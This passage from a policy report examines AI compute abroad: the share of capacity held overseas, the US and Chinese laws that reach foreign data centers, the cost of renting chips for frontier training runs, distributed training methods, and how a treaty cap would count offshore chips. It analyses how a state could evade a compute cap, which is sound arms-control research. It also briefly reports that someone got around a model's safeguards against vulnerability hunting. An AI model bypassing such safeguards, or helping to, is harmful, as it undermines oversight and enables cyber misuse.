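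Growth at home affects the share abroad about as much as construction abroad does. The share is 20% if foreign capacity reaches the high case and American capacity also grows quickly, and 10% if both grow slowly. A share between 10% and 20% seems more likely than either extreme, because each extreme would require nearly every assumption to be wrong in the same direction.

### Electricity, export rules and delays

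A shortage of electricity in the United States is the strongest reason to expect a higher share. The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. But Europe and Japan are also advanced economies and buy the same transformers, so a shortage would favor places with spare power or fast permits, such as the Gulf, more than Europe. American companies could also keep more of the new chips at home by building gas plants next to their data centers.

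Export rules affect both the number of chips abroad and who controls them. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries a basic allowance of 790 million TPP of advanced chips each, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), a country could have received up to twice that allowance by aligning with American chip controls. In ten months of 2026, the sites in Johor and on Batam added about seven times the combined basic allowance of Malaysia and Indonesia. Similar limits today, if they again exempted approved American cloud companies, would slow foreign companies most and leave the American companies with a larger share of the compute built abroad.

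The November 2026 rule's exemption for American-headquartered recipients has a similar but weaker effect. Tighter terms for American companies themselves, such as requiring them to keep a fixed proportion of their chips in the United States, would directly lower the offshore share.

Delays abroad would also reduce the share in 2030, even if companies eventually finished every project. The Gulf is the region most exposed to delays after the Iranian attacks on data centers there. If none of its 4 gigawatts in the high case were running by the end of 2030, and the chips for them were still in storage, the American share abroad would be 26% instead of 29%. Losing Europe's 10 gigawatts instead would lower the share to 20%. Delays at home would raise the share if companies sent the waiting chips abroad.

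American companies could also expand abroad by taking over capacity that Chinese tenants have to give up. If they rented 1 million H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia that had served Chinese firms, they would gain about 1.25 gigawatts without building data centers or moving any chips. In the low case, that would raise the American share abroad from 7% to almost 8%. Chinese firms would lose nearly all the compute they are currently estimated to rent.

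## What American and Chinese law can order a foreign data center to do

The United States and China can each reach a foreign data center through a company they govern, and the United States can also reach it through the chips themselves. Either government might use that power to order a company to hand over data, refuse a customer, shut down the machines, or run a training job for the state. American law is strongest on the first two orders. Chinese law gives Beijing wide power over a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, but very little over the foreign company that owns or operates them.

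| Law | What it lets the government order | Who has to obey | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CLOUD Act (2018) | Disclosure of customers' data, with a warrant or similar demand | Cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction | Yes, wherever the data is |
| US: Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A license before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled item | Anyone who supplies or holds the item | Yes, the duty follows the chip |
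| US: International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An end to dealings with a sanctioned party | American citizens and companies, and anyone in the United States | Foreign branches, but usually not foreign subsidiaries |
| US: Defense Production Act (1950) | Priority for defense orders, acceptance of contracts, allocation of services | Companies in the United States | Untested |
| China: National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support for intelligence work | Chinese organizations and citizens | Disputed for foreign subsidiaries |
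| China: Data Security Law (2021) | Data for security agencies, and approval before data stored in China goes to foreign courts or police | Organizations and individuals in China | Partial |
| China: Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Refusal to help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers discriminatory | On paper, any organization or individual | Mainly through assets and business in China |
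| China: Export Control Law (2020) | A license before controlled goods or technology leave China | Exporters, and some foreign buyers | Partial |

### Handing over data

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Department of Justice's *United States v Microsoft Corporation Petition* asked the Supreme Court whether an American provider must obey a warrant for messages it has chosen to store abroad. Congress settled the question by passing the Act in March 2018, before the Court ruled. The section it added to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers anything in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

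American investigators could therefore demand the customer's name, its payments, and any logs of its chip use that Oracle keeps for a cluster it runs in Johor. With a warrant, they could probably also get stored files, perhaps including a model's weights. The Act is less useful against a colocation company, which may hold almost no data about what its tenants do. It also serves criminal investigations, and training a model above a treaty limit would not be a crime unless Congress made it one, although using chips without a required export license can already be a crime.

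China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes this as a standing duty that no independent court can limit and no transparency rule would expose. Cory, a critic of Beijing's data policy, concedes that no one can tell from public evidence whether the state deliberately gathers foreign data through Chinese companies. Lawyers for Huawei have argued that the duty does not extend to its subsidiaries abroad. That dispute matters little for a rented cluster, because engineers at the parent company in China can log in and copy the files themselves.

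Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If a Hangzhou developer sends the logs of a Malaysian training run back to China and deletes the originals, it would need Beijing's permission to give them to American investigators.

### Refusing a customer

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a license to move controlled items, and the foreign direct product rule extends this to some goods made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American software and machinery. If a foreign-made chip depends on such technology and is powerful enough, American regulations treat it much like a chip made in California. A Malaysian company then needs a license to send it to China, even if neither the company nor the chip has ever been in the United States.

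The duty applies to the Singaporean owner and the Japanese operator of the hypothetical Bangkok cluster as much as to an American company. But export law governs transactions such as shipments and transfers, and an operator makes no new transaction by running lawfully received chips for the same user and purpose. A change in the end use or end user within a country counts as a transfer under the export regulations, and section 744.24 applies that principle to remote access.

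Sanctions fit the sale of a service better. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. If Treasury imposed full sanctions on ByteDance, Oracle would have to stop serving it in Johor. The ban usually would not cover an American company's separately incorporated Malaysian subsidiary, but the parent could not approve or assist the subsidiary's dealings with ByteDance.

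IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. This exception could plausibly protect the answers a foreign user gets from an AI model, but it seems much less likely to protect the rental of 10,000 chips.

In the best-known case of an American cloud company and a sanctioned foreigner, President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Khan lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to a Swiss email provider, according to an AP report cited by JusticeInfo. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court. In Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, the company says it stayed in touch with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account, and heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*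 describes a continuing dispute over who disconnected him. The episode shows that a foreign official in an allied country can lose his account because of sanctions, but a single mailbox is weak evidence of what a company would do with a customer worth billions.

Microsoft has also cut off part of a foreign government though no sanctions required it to, so an operator can evidently single out one customer when it wants to. In September 2025, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after a review prompted by press allegations (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

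### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Someone had found a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities, and officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

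Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement on June 26. It withdrew the controls completely on June 30, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

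The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but his order applied worldwide. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which Commerce had apparently never used. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that access to a model is an export, since a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code.

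The government could argue that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, existing rules count against that argument. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it.

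An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, when the models had been offline for 11 days. Commerce dropped the controls a week later. The practical outcome of a forbidden 36-day run could also be decided before a court considers the law.

The letter also weakens an earlier inference that Washington would act slowly. BIS took 26 months to list Megaspeed, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the Anthropic letter went through no review by other departments and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). A determined secretary can therefore act within a day. It helped that Anthropic was an American company that could shut off its own product centrally. A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant might not have complied until it was sued.

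Congress could remove some of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. IAPS warns that the Senate version covers only companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure. A Chinese developer could still train on a managed service, where the provider sets up the machines and software for the customer. The House version is broad enough that it may also give BIS clear power over access to AI models.

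### Switching off the machines

None of the four American laws plainly lets the US government order a foreign company to turn off its chips. BIS can forbid the company to serve a particular customer. American export regulations also prohibit anyone from using or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, so a cautious operator might shut down the affected servers, but it could then lawfully restart them for another customer.

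Washington has more power over an American operator. IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" as well as prohibit, so the president could probably order an operator to stop running machines for a sanctioned Chinese tenant. IEEPA would fit badly if both the operator and its customer were American. If xAI trained a forbidden model on its own chips in Saudi Arabia, for example, the order might not involve any property in which a foreigner had an interest. A compute cap would therefore need its own American statute, one that let the government stop a training run because of its size.

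### Running a training job for the state

A government breaking a cap would rather persuade companies than compel them. If an American company refused, the president could use Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. It lets him put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, make a capable company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

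In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's power to have its orders filled first well established. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. The other two powers are largely untested, and presidents have hardly allocated anything under the Act since the 1950s. By default, a company may reject an order for a service it does not perform.

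Oracle and Amazon already rent out clusters commercially, so the government should have a fairly strong claim to be served before their other customers. Forcing OpenAI to develop a new model would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion about forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude, which he thinks a court could regard as a demand for a new product.

It is unclear whether the Act extends to chips abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's purpose as shaping domestic industry, and American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The government could argue that it was ordering Microsoft in Washington State, whose staff could then assign machines in Abu Dhabi to the job. That argument would not work for chips that G42 owns and runs, at least until G42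 becomes an American company.

The Act might not be in force. Its main powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of a temporary spending law included an extension. The president signed the law in early September, and it runs until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the extension, the extension probably ends the same day. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies, disasters and public health crises, though a president preparing a breakout could presumably declare an emergency first.

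Beijing has an easier way to start a training run. It can tell ByteDance what to train, and ByteDance's lease already lets it choose what to run, so the landlord does not have to agree or even know. Formal law matters less in China than in the United States, because Cory is probably right that a large Chinese company has no court where it could safely challenge a government order.

### Chinese tenants and foreign landlords

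Beijing's position is much weaker when a data center operator wants to drop a Chinese customer. No Chinese law can make Datasection keep its Osaka data center running for Tencent. The most relevant law is the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids organizations to carry out or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. If Datasection cancelled the contract to satisfy BIS, Tencent could sue it in China for damages. A Japanese court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment, so it would harm Datasection only if the company had property or customers in China.

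A large international operator has more to lose, because Beijing can freeze its assets in China, refuse visas to its managers and forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. These penalties may make the operator hesitate to evict a Chinese tenant, but they don't give Beijing a way to keep the tenant's servers running.

Export controls give China a different kind of pressure. In October 2025, Beijing announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The plan resembled the American foreign direct product rule, but Beijing suspended it the next month as part of a trade truce. Such controls could make servers and chipmaking equipment harder to build. They would do little to a cluster that is already running, and China has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule that applies its law to an Nvidia chip in Johor.

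Beijing can directly order a Chinese company that runs a data center abroad. Measured by value, Chinese companies operated only 5% of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' sample and almost none of the AI projects, though the sample probably misses many Chinese data centers.

### Beijing's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

China has shown that it can undo a deal between two foreign companies if it has power over the right people and assets. Manus is an AI service that browses the web and writes reports. The start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the start-up that December for about $2 billion.

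In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country (The Next Web, 2026, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*). On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Beijing reportedly gave the parties several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state.

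The order was awkward to carry out because the investors had already received their money, Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta had built much of the technology into its own systems (The Straits Times, *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*). Meta still complied. By June, it had cut Manus off from Meta's internal data (Tolomia, *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition*, 2026), and early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data created since the sale (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

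Singapore registration clearly gives little protection to a company whose founders can be stopped at a Chinese airport. Megaspeed could be similarly exposed, since a manager there said most of its directors were based in China. But Datasection and Oracle are not in that position, so the Manus case is weak evidence about Beijing's power over an ordinary foreign landlord. The reversal was also slow. Beijing took four months to order it, and Meta was still unwinding the deal more than three months later.

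### What a host state can do in reply

A host can make it illegal for companies on its territory to obey a foreign order. The European Union's blocking statute does this for certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, though it does not list the American chip rules. The statute's main test began in 2018, when a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary moved to cut off phone and internet service to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the statute, but that judges also had to consider whether keeping the contract would do the company disproportionate economic harm. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States, so the harm could have been severe. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia could make the same argument.

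Courts can act faster than that. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Because the sanctions were European and Microsoft restored service before the court ruled on the merits, the case doesn't show whether a local court could prevail over a direct American order.

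Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask an American court to cancel a demand for data if the demand conflicts with the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. Malaysia and the UAE have no such agreement.

The host country's police can cut a data center's power or stop anyone from removing servers, and its government can take control of a company's decisions, as the Dutch government did with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Keeping a cluster running would still require the operator's passwords and engineers, who may be in another country.

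Some Europeans are preparing for that problem. In November 2025, the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's services running for European government customers if a foreign government ordered a cut-off (Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025)). The services run in a separate cloud called Delos. To protect a training cluster in the same way, a host would need to arrange for a stock of spare parts and local engineers with full access before any dispute began.

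An operator facing conflicting orders from two governments will usually weigh which one can hurt it more. For an operator in Malaysia, that is probably still the United States. Japan or Germany could protect an operator more credibly than Malaysia could, but they have less reason to defend a Chinese tenant.

### The case for using operators as a lever

Export controls work best before a chip is delivered. Richardson and colleagues argue that Washington can regulate chips already installed through the American companies that operate them, and that this may be its most far-reaching tool after export controls. Operators could keep records of compute use, check whether developers keep their promises and enforce limits. With American companies running 48% of the foreign projects by value, and a larger share of the AI projects, Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington may have a legal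 claim on up to 80% of the world's AI data center capacity.

They expect the tool to become more important if other countries learn to make good chips without American technology. Washington would then lose much of its power over hardware, but it could still give orders to American operators such as Microsoft. They also think Washington would have to negotiate with host states, and they suggest encouraging American companies to keep running data centers in strategic places. Orders to operators would help less in countries such as India and South Korea, where many large projects have no identified American operator.

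Customers may leave if Washington uses this power often. Khan's loss of his mailbox started a European debate about an American "kill switch", and the SAP agreement followed within months. The Anthropic order affected far more people. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it created uncertainty among allies who had relied on the models for cyber defense.

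This objection is convincing for email and ordinary cloud storage, where a European company can offer something similar. It is weaker for frontier training in the next few years. A customer that leaves Oracle for Datasection still uses Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American export law. But Washington would lose the quick cooperation of an American company and have to rely on a Japanese one, or on the Japanese government. Chinese developers have the strongest reason to switch, and they are also the customers Washington would most want to cut off.

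## Renting enough chips for a frontier training run

A state that wants to break a compute cap could have its companies rent computing power abroad for a few months instead of building data centers and importing chips. This looks quite feasible for a run of 10^25 FLOP. For a run as large as the biggest known ones, either the American or the Chinese government could find the money, but the chips would be much harder to get.

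### How many chips, and at what rent

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. To repeat it in 90 days at 40% utilization, a developer would need this many H100s:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 163,000

The cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned in Malaysia would need six months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A run ten times larger would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 90 days.

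The chip's peak speed comes from a specification, but the 90 days and the 40% utilization are assumptions, and the size of the run is an estimate. The developer needs 217,000 H100s at 30% utilization and 130,000 at 50%. The number format has an even larger effect. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers and still reaches 40% of the higher peak speed, it needs only about 81,000 H100s, and ByteDance's planned cluster could finish in three months instead of six.

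Grok 4 may no longer hold the record. An unofficial estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate relies on a guess about Anthropic's hardware, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, and assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilization. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, projects about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the largest models of 2028. If that is right, a cluster that could match the frontier today would be far too small to do so in two years.

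These figures also leave out failed attempts and experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" normally means only the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, considers experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. A state could do most of these experiments on its own chips at home before renting any.

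The next table gives the number of chips and the rent for training runs of different sizes. It assumes that an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that rate from a transaction index in mid-October 2026. The median advertised rate was $3.53.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent for 90 days | Rent under a three-year contract |
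|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | $2 million | $23 million |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | $19 million | $230 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | $190 million | $2.3 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 163,000 | $960 million | $12 billion |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (LessWrong estimate for Mythos) | 423,000 | $2.5 billion | $30 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1.6 million | $9.6 billion | $117 billion |

Newer chips would not change these sums much. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, or about $1.80 per H100-equivalent if they were B200s. That discount relative to H100s has probably shrunk. By October, B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents only 35%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

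### What the rental market can supply

King's upper bound for the chips that cloud companies could rent out was about 9 million H100-equivalents, including chips that other customers are already using. A run the size of Grok 4 would take less than 2% of that total.

Frontier developers already rent much of their compute, but they use only part of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google, Meta and thousands of smaller customers were using most of the rest, so a state that needed chips quickly would have to outbid them or wait for their contracts to end.

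CoreWeave, an American company, is one of the largest "neoclouds", firms that buy Nvidia chips mainly to rent them out. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, CoreWeave's whole fleet would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the 200 megawatts it added in the third quarter would be about 130,000. A renter repeating Grok 4 would therefore need more chips than CoreWeave added that quarter, and the tenfold run would need more than its entire fleet.

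Very little of this capacity is vacant. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in spring 2026 that providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of AI chip, and that customers were keeping what they had despite rising prices. One-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

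The shortage had not eased by autumn. Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* ("AI computing prices are rising more than expected") reports that the chief revenue officer of Nebius, another neocloud, expected to sell all the capacity due to open in 2027 and thought 2028 might be similar. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts in November that he could sell everything immediately to waiting buyers but was holding some capacity back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave therefore had chips available, but a new customer would have to compete with the buyers already waiting.

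Contract terms are an obstacle too. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) identified only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals by mid-year, and some of those wanted up to 100% of the contract's value in advance. A state would therefore have to pay something closer to the last column of the table than to the 90-day rent. A prepaid three-year contract for 163,000 H100s would cost $12 billion, more than the $9 billion in prepayments and deposits that CoreWeave expected from all its customers over three months. The tenfold run would cost nearly as much as CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog of future revenue.

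Clusters big enough for a frontier training run sometimes come up for rent. If the 100,000 chips in Oracle's abandoned deal with Tencent were B200s on one fast network, they would have equaled about 228,000 H100s and could have repeated Grok 4's training run in 64 days.

### Training across distant data centers

A renter who cannot find 163,000 chips in one place might try to combine several smaller clusters, but ordinary training requires the clusters to exchange results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a site has to send about 2 terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds on a line of 100 gigabits per second. A large cluster may need only a few seconds to calculate the step, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

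Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without consulting the others. It then compares its current weights with the weights it had *H* steps earlier, and the sites average the differences:

average change = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (weights *H* steps ago − current weights)

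The sum runs over all *M* sites. A second optimizer updates the shared model using the average and some momentum from earlier updates, and every site continues from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of about *H*. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which also lowers the peak load on the line. The sites can keep training while a fragment is in transit, with little loss of quality if the delay is short.

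The sites still had to stay synchronized, so one slow or broken site delayed the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement. A central program merges the updates that arrive in time, waits briefly for late ones if the schedule allows, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can rejoin later.

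*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

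Rented clusters would probably contain different kinds of chips, and the team also tested such a mix. It trained a small model on two generations of Google's own chips, whose speeds differed by at least 18%. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every site had to wait for the slowest, and 100% of the time with the decoupled method. The model's scores with the decoupled method were about the same (55.3 against 54.4 on text, 37.0 against 37.6 on images).

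These results are impressive, but the models were very small. The largest run in the paper whose compute can be calculated trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A standard approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Google's researchers found that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow, so the difference in scale might not matter. Nobody has published a test near frontier size, though, and a state would be taking a considerable risk by making the first attempt during a breakout.

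The connections would also have to be much faster. A trillion-parameter model has 83 times as many weights as the 12-billion-parameter one, so sites that exchanged them as often would need roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second. Exchanging weights less often would reduce this, but the sites' copies of the model would drift further apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies this as DiLoCo's main weakness, since the savings in communication "come at the cost of aggregation quality". *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly at all times. In its experiments this kept the chips busier, but some models learned a little less well than with ordinary DiLoCo.

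The new method's resilience may be its most troubling feature for arms control. If eight operators each host part of a run and one closes the account, the other seven can continue at about seven-eighths of the speed. Authorities would have to reach most of the operators to stop the run. But the developer would have placed eight large orders instead of one, and any of the eight sellers could report it.

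### The rush of November 2026

On November 8, 2026, Jensen Huang's personal ties to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, became a public scandal. Four days later, Reuters reported that Chinese AI firms were rushing to rent extra Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened its rules.

*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, relied on three unnamed people who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure overseas capacity, and that some companies had already asked data center operators about reservations. Smaller developers were considering approaching the main providers in Southeast Asia. All of these companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. Traders in China were stockpiling smuggled chips in case of a wider crackdown.

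BIS, rather than Congress, imposed the limits, which took effect on November 19. Even a company that had obtained 163,000 H100s on the first day of the scandal would have completed only 12% of a 90-day run by then. The rule's 90-day transition was for existing arrangements, so a new reservation for unused chips probably didn't help the company that held it.

The rush shows how quickly a surge can become public when many companies approach the same few sellers at once. It took only four days, and the sellers knew earlier. But the report described only inquiries and internal discussions, with no quantities or signed contracts, so it is little help in estimating how many chips the companies could have obtained. As far as anyone has reported, the rush did not cause the rule.

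A single company renting quietly can avoid attention for much longer. ByteDance did so in Norway until its landlord planned a share sale. But that cluster was less than 3% of the size needed to repeat Grok 4, and a much larger order would be harder to overlook. Even then, an order shows a cluster's size but not its purpose. Most companies that rushed to reserve chips in November presumably wanted to protect their ordinary business. Under a cap, an inspector who saw a similar burst of orders would have to work out whether companies feared losing access or a government was preparing a breakout.

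### How much time renting would save

Renting avoids the cost of building a data center, which was about $35 billion at New Carlisle, but its main advantage is that it saves construction time. Connecting even a 100-megawatt site to the American grid has typically taken about two years, whereas a rented cluster already has power, cooling and a network, and has been tested. If a Chinese developer found a seller while spending eight weeks preparing its data and software, as the engineers who trained in Malaysia did, it could finish a run the size of Grok 4 on 163,000 H100s less than five months after deciding to rent. On ByteDance's planned cluster, the same process would take almost eight months, which is still much faster than building a data center.

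The main difficulty is finding a seller. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. CoreWeave and several other big neoclouds are also American. A Chinese buyer would have to seek a frontier-sized cluster mostly from American companies, which now need a license to supply it abroad. They also have little commercial reason to take the risk while other customers are waiting. If one agreed, Washington could still order it to end the customer's access during the run.

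The shortage of chips is a safeguard that a slump in AI spending could weaken. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, and its share price fell sharply before the November results because investors feared a slowdown in that spending. In a slump, an indebted operator might welcome any customer that paid in advance. A compute cap could itself cause the slump. If the largest developers had to stop their biggest runs, they would need fewer chips for training, and some of the clusters they now rent would become available. Estimates of breakout time based on the tight market of 2026 could therefore be too long once a cap is in force.

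Smaller runs need neither a giant cluster nor a giant seller. A run of 10^25 FLOP would exceed the stricter proposed ceilings, yet it needs only 3,250 H100s for three months. Even under a three-year contract, the rent would total $230 million. An order of that size would not stand out among a neocloud's ordinary business, although an order from a Chinese customer would be four times the threshold in the American rule. Renting could shorten the breakout time for such a run to a few months, and the shortage of frontier-sized clusters would not prevent this.

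American developers would need the rental market less in a breakout. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is ten times what a repeat of Grok 4 requires, though the chips are spread over many sites. For a run ten times larger than Grok 4's, OpenAI would have had to stop almost all its other work, including serving customers, or rent from other American companies. It would not need an export license to rent chips in the United States.

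## Whether offshore compute counts toward a national cap

A treaty that limits how many AI chips a country may hold has to specify which country's cap a chip in Johor or Abu Dhabi counts toward. Negotiators could assign the chip by its location, its owner or operator, its user, or the government with jurisdiction or control over it. The choice could add more than a million H100-equivalents to the American or the Chinese total, and companies would rearrange their business to suit the rule.

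### Four counting rules and three data centers

A territory rule assigns each chip to the state where it is located. An operator rule assigns it to the home state of the company that owns or runs it. A user rule assigns it to the home state of the company that uses it, even if that company rents it for only a few weeks. A control rule assigns it to any state with jurisdiction or control over it, wherever the chip is.

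Three simplified examples show how far the results differ:

- In Johor, a Malaysian company owns and runs 82,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster that ByteDance planned with Aolani, and rents them all to ByteDance.
- In the UAE, Microsoft owns and runs about 26,000, including those that Washington licensed in 2025. It is assumed here to use half of them itself and rent the other half to Emirati customers.
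- Also in the UAE, G42 owns and runs 80,000, the most that its 2025 approval allowed, and rents them all to an American AI laboratory.

The table assumes that only the United States and China have joined the treaty. It divides the control rule into a narrow version, which covers chips that a state's companies operate or choose the workloads for, and a broad version, which covers any chip the state has legal power over.

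| Rule | The United States counts | China counts | Nobody counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0 | 0 | 188,000 (all three sites) | 0 |
| Owner or operator | 26,000 (Microsoft) | 0 | 162,000 (Johor, G42) | 0 |
| User | 93,000 (G42, half of Microsoft) | 82,000 (Johor) | 13,000 (half of Microsoft) | 0 |
| Control, narrow | 106,000 (G42, Microsoft) | 82,000 (Johor) | 0 | 0 |
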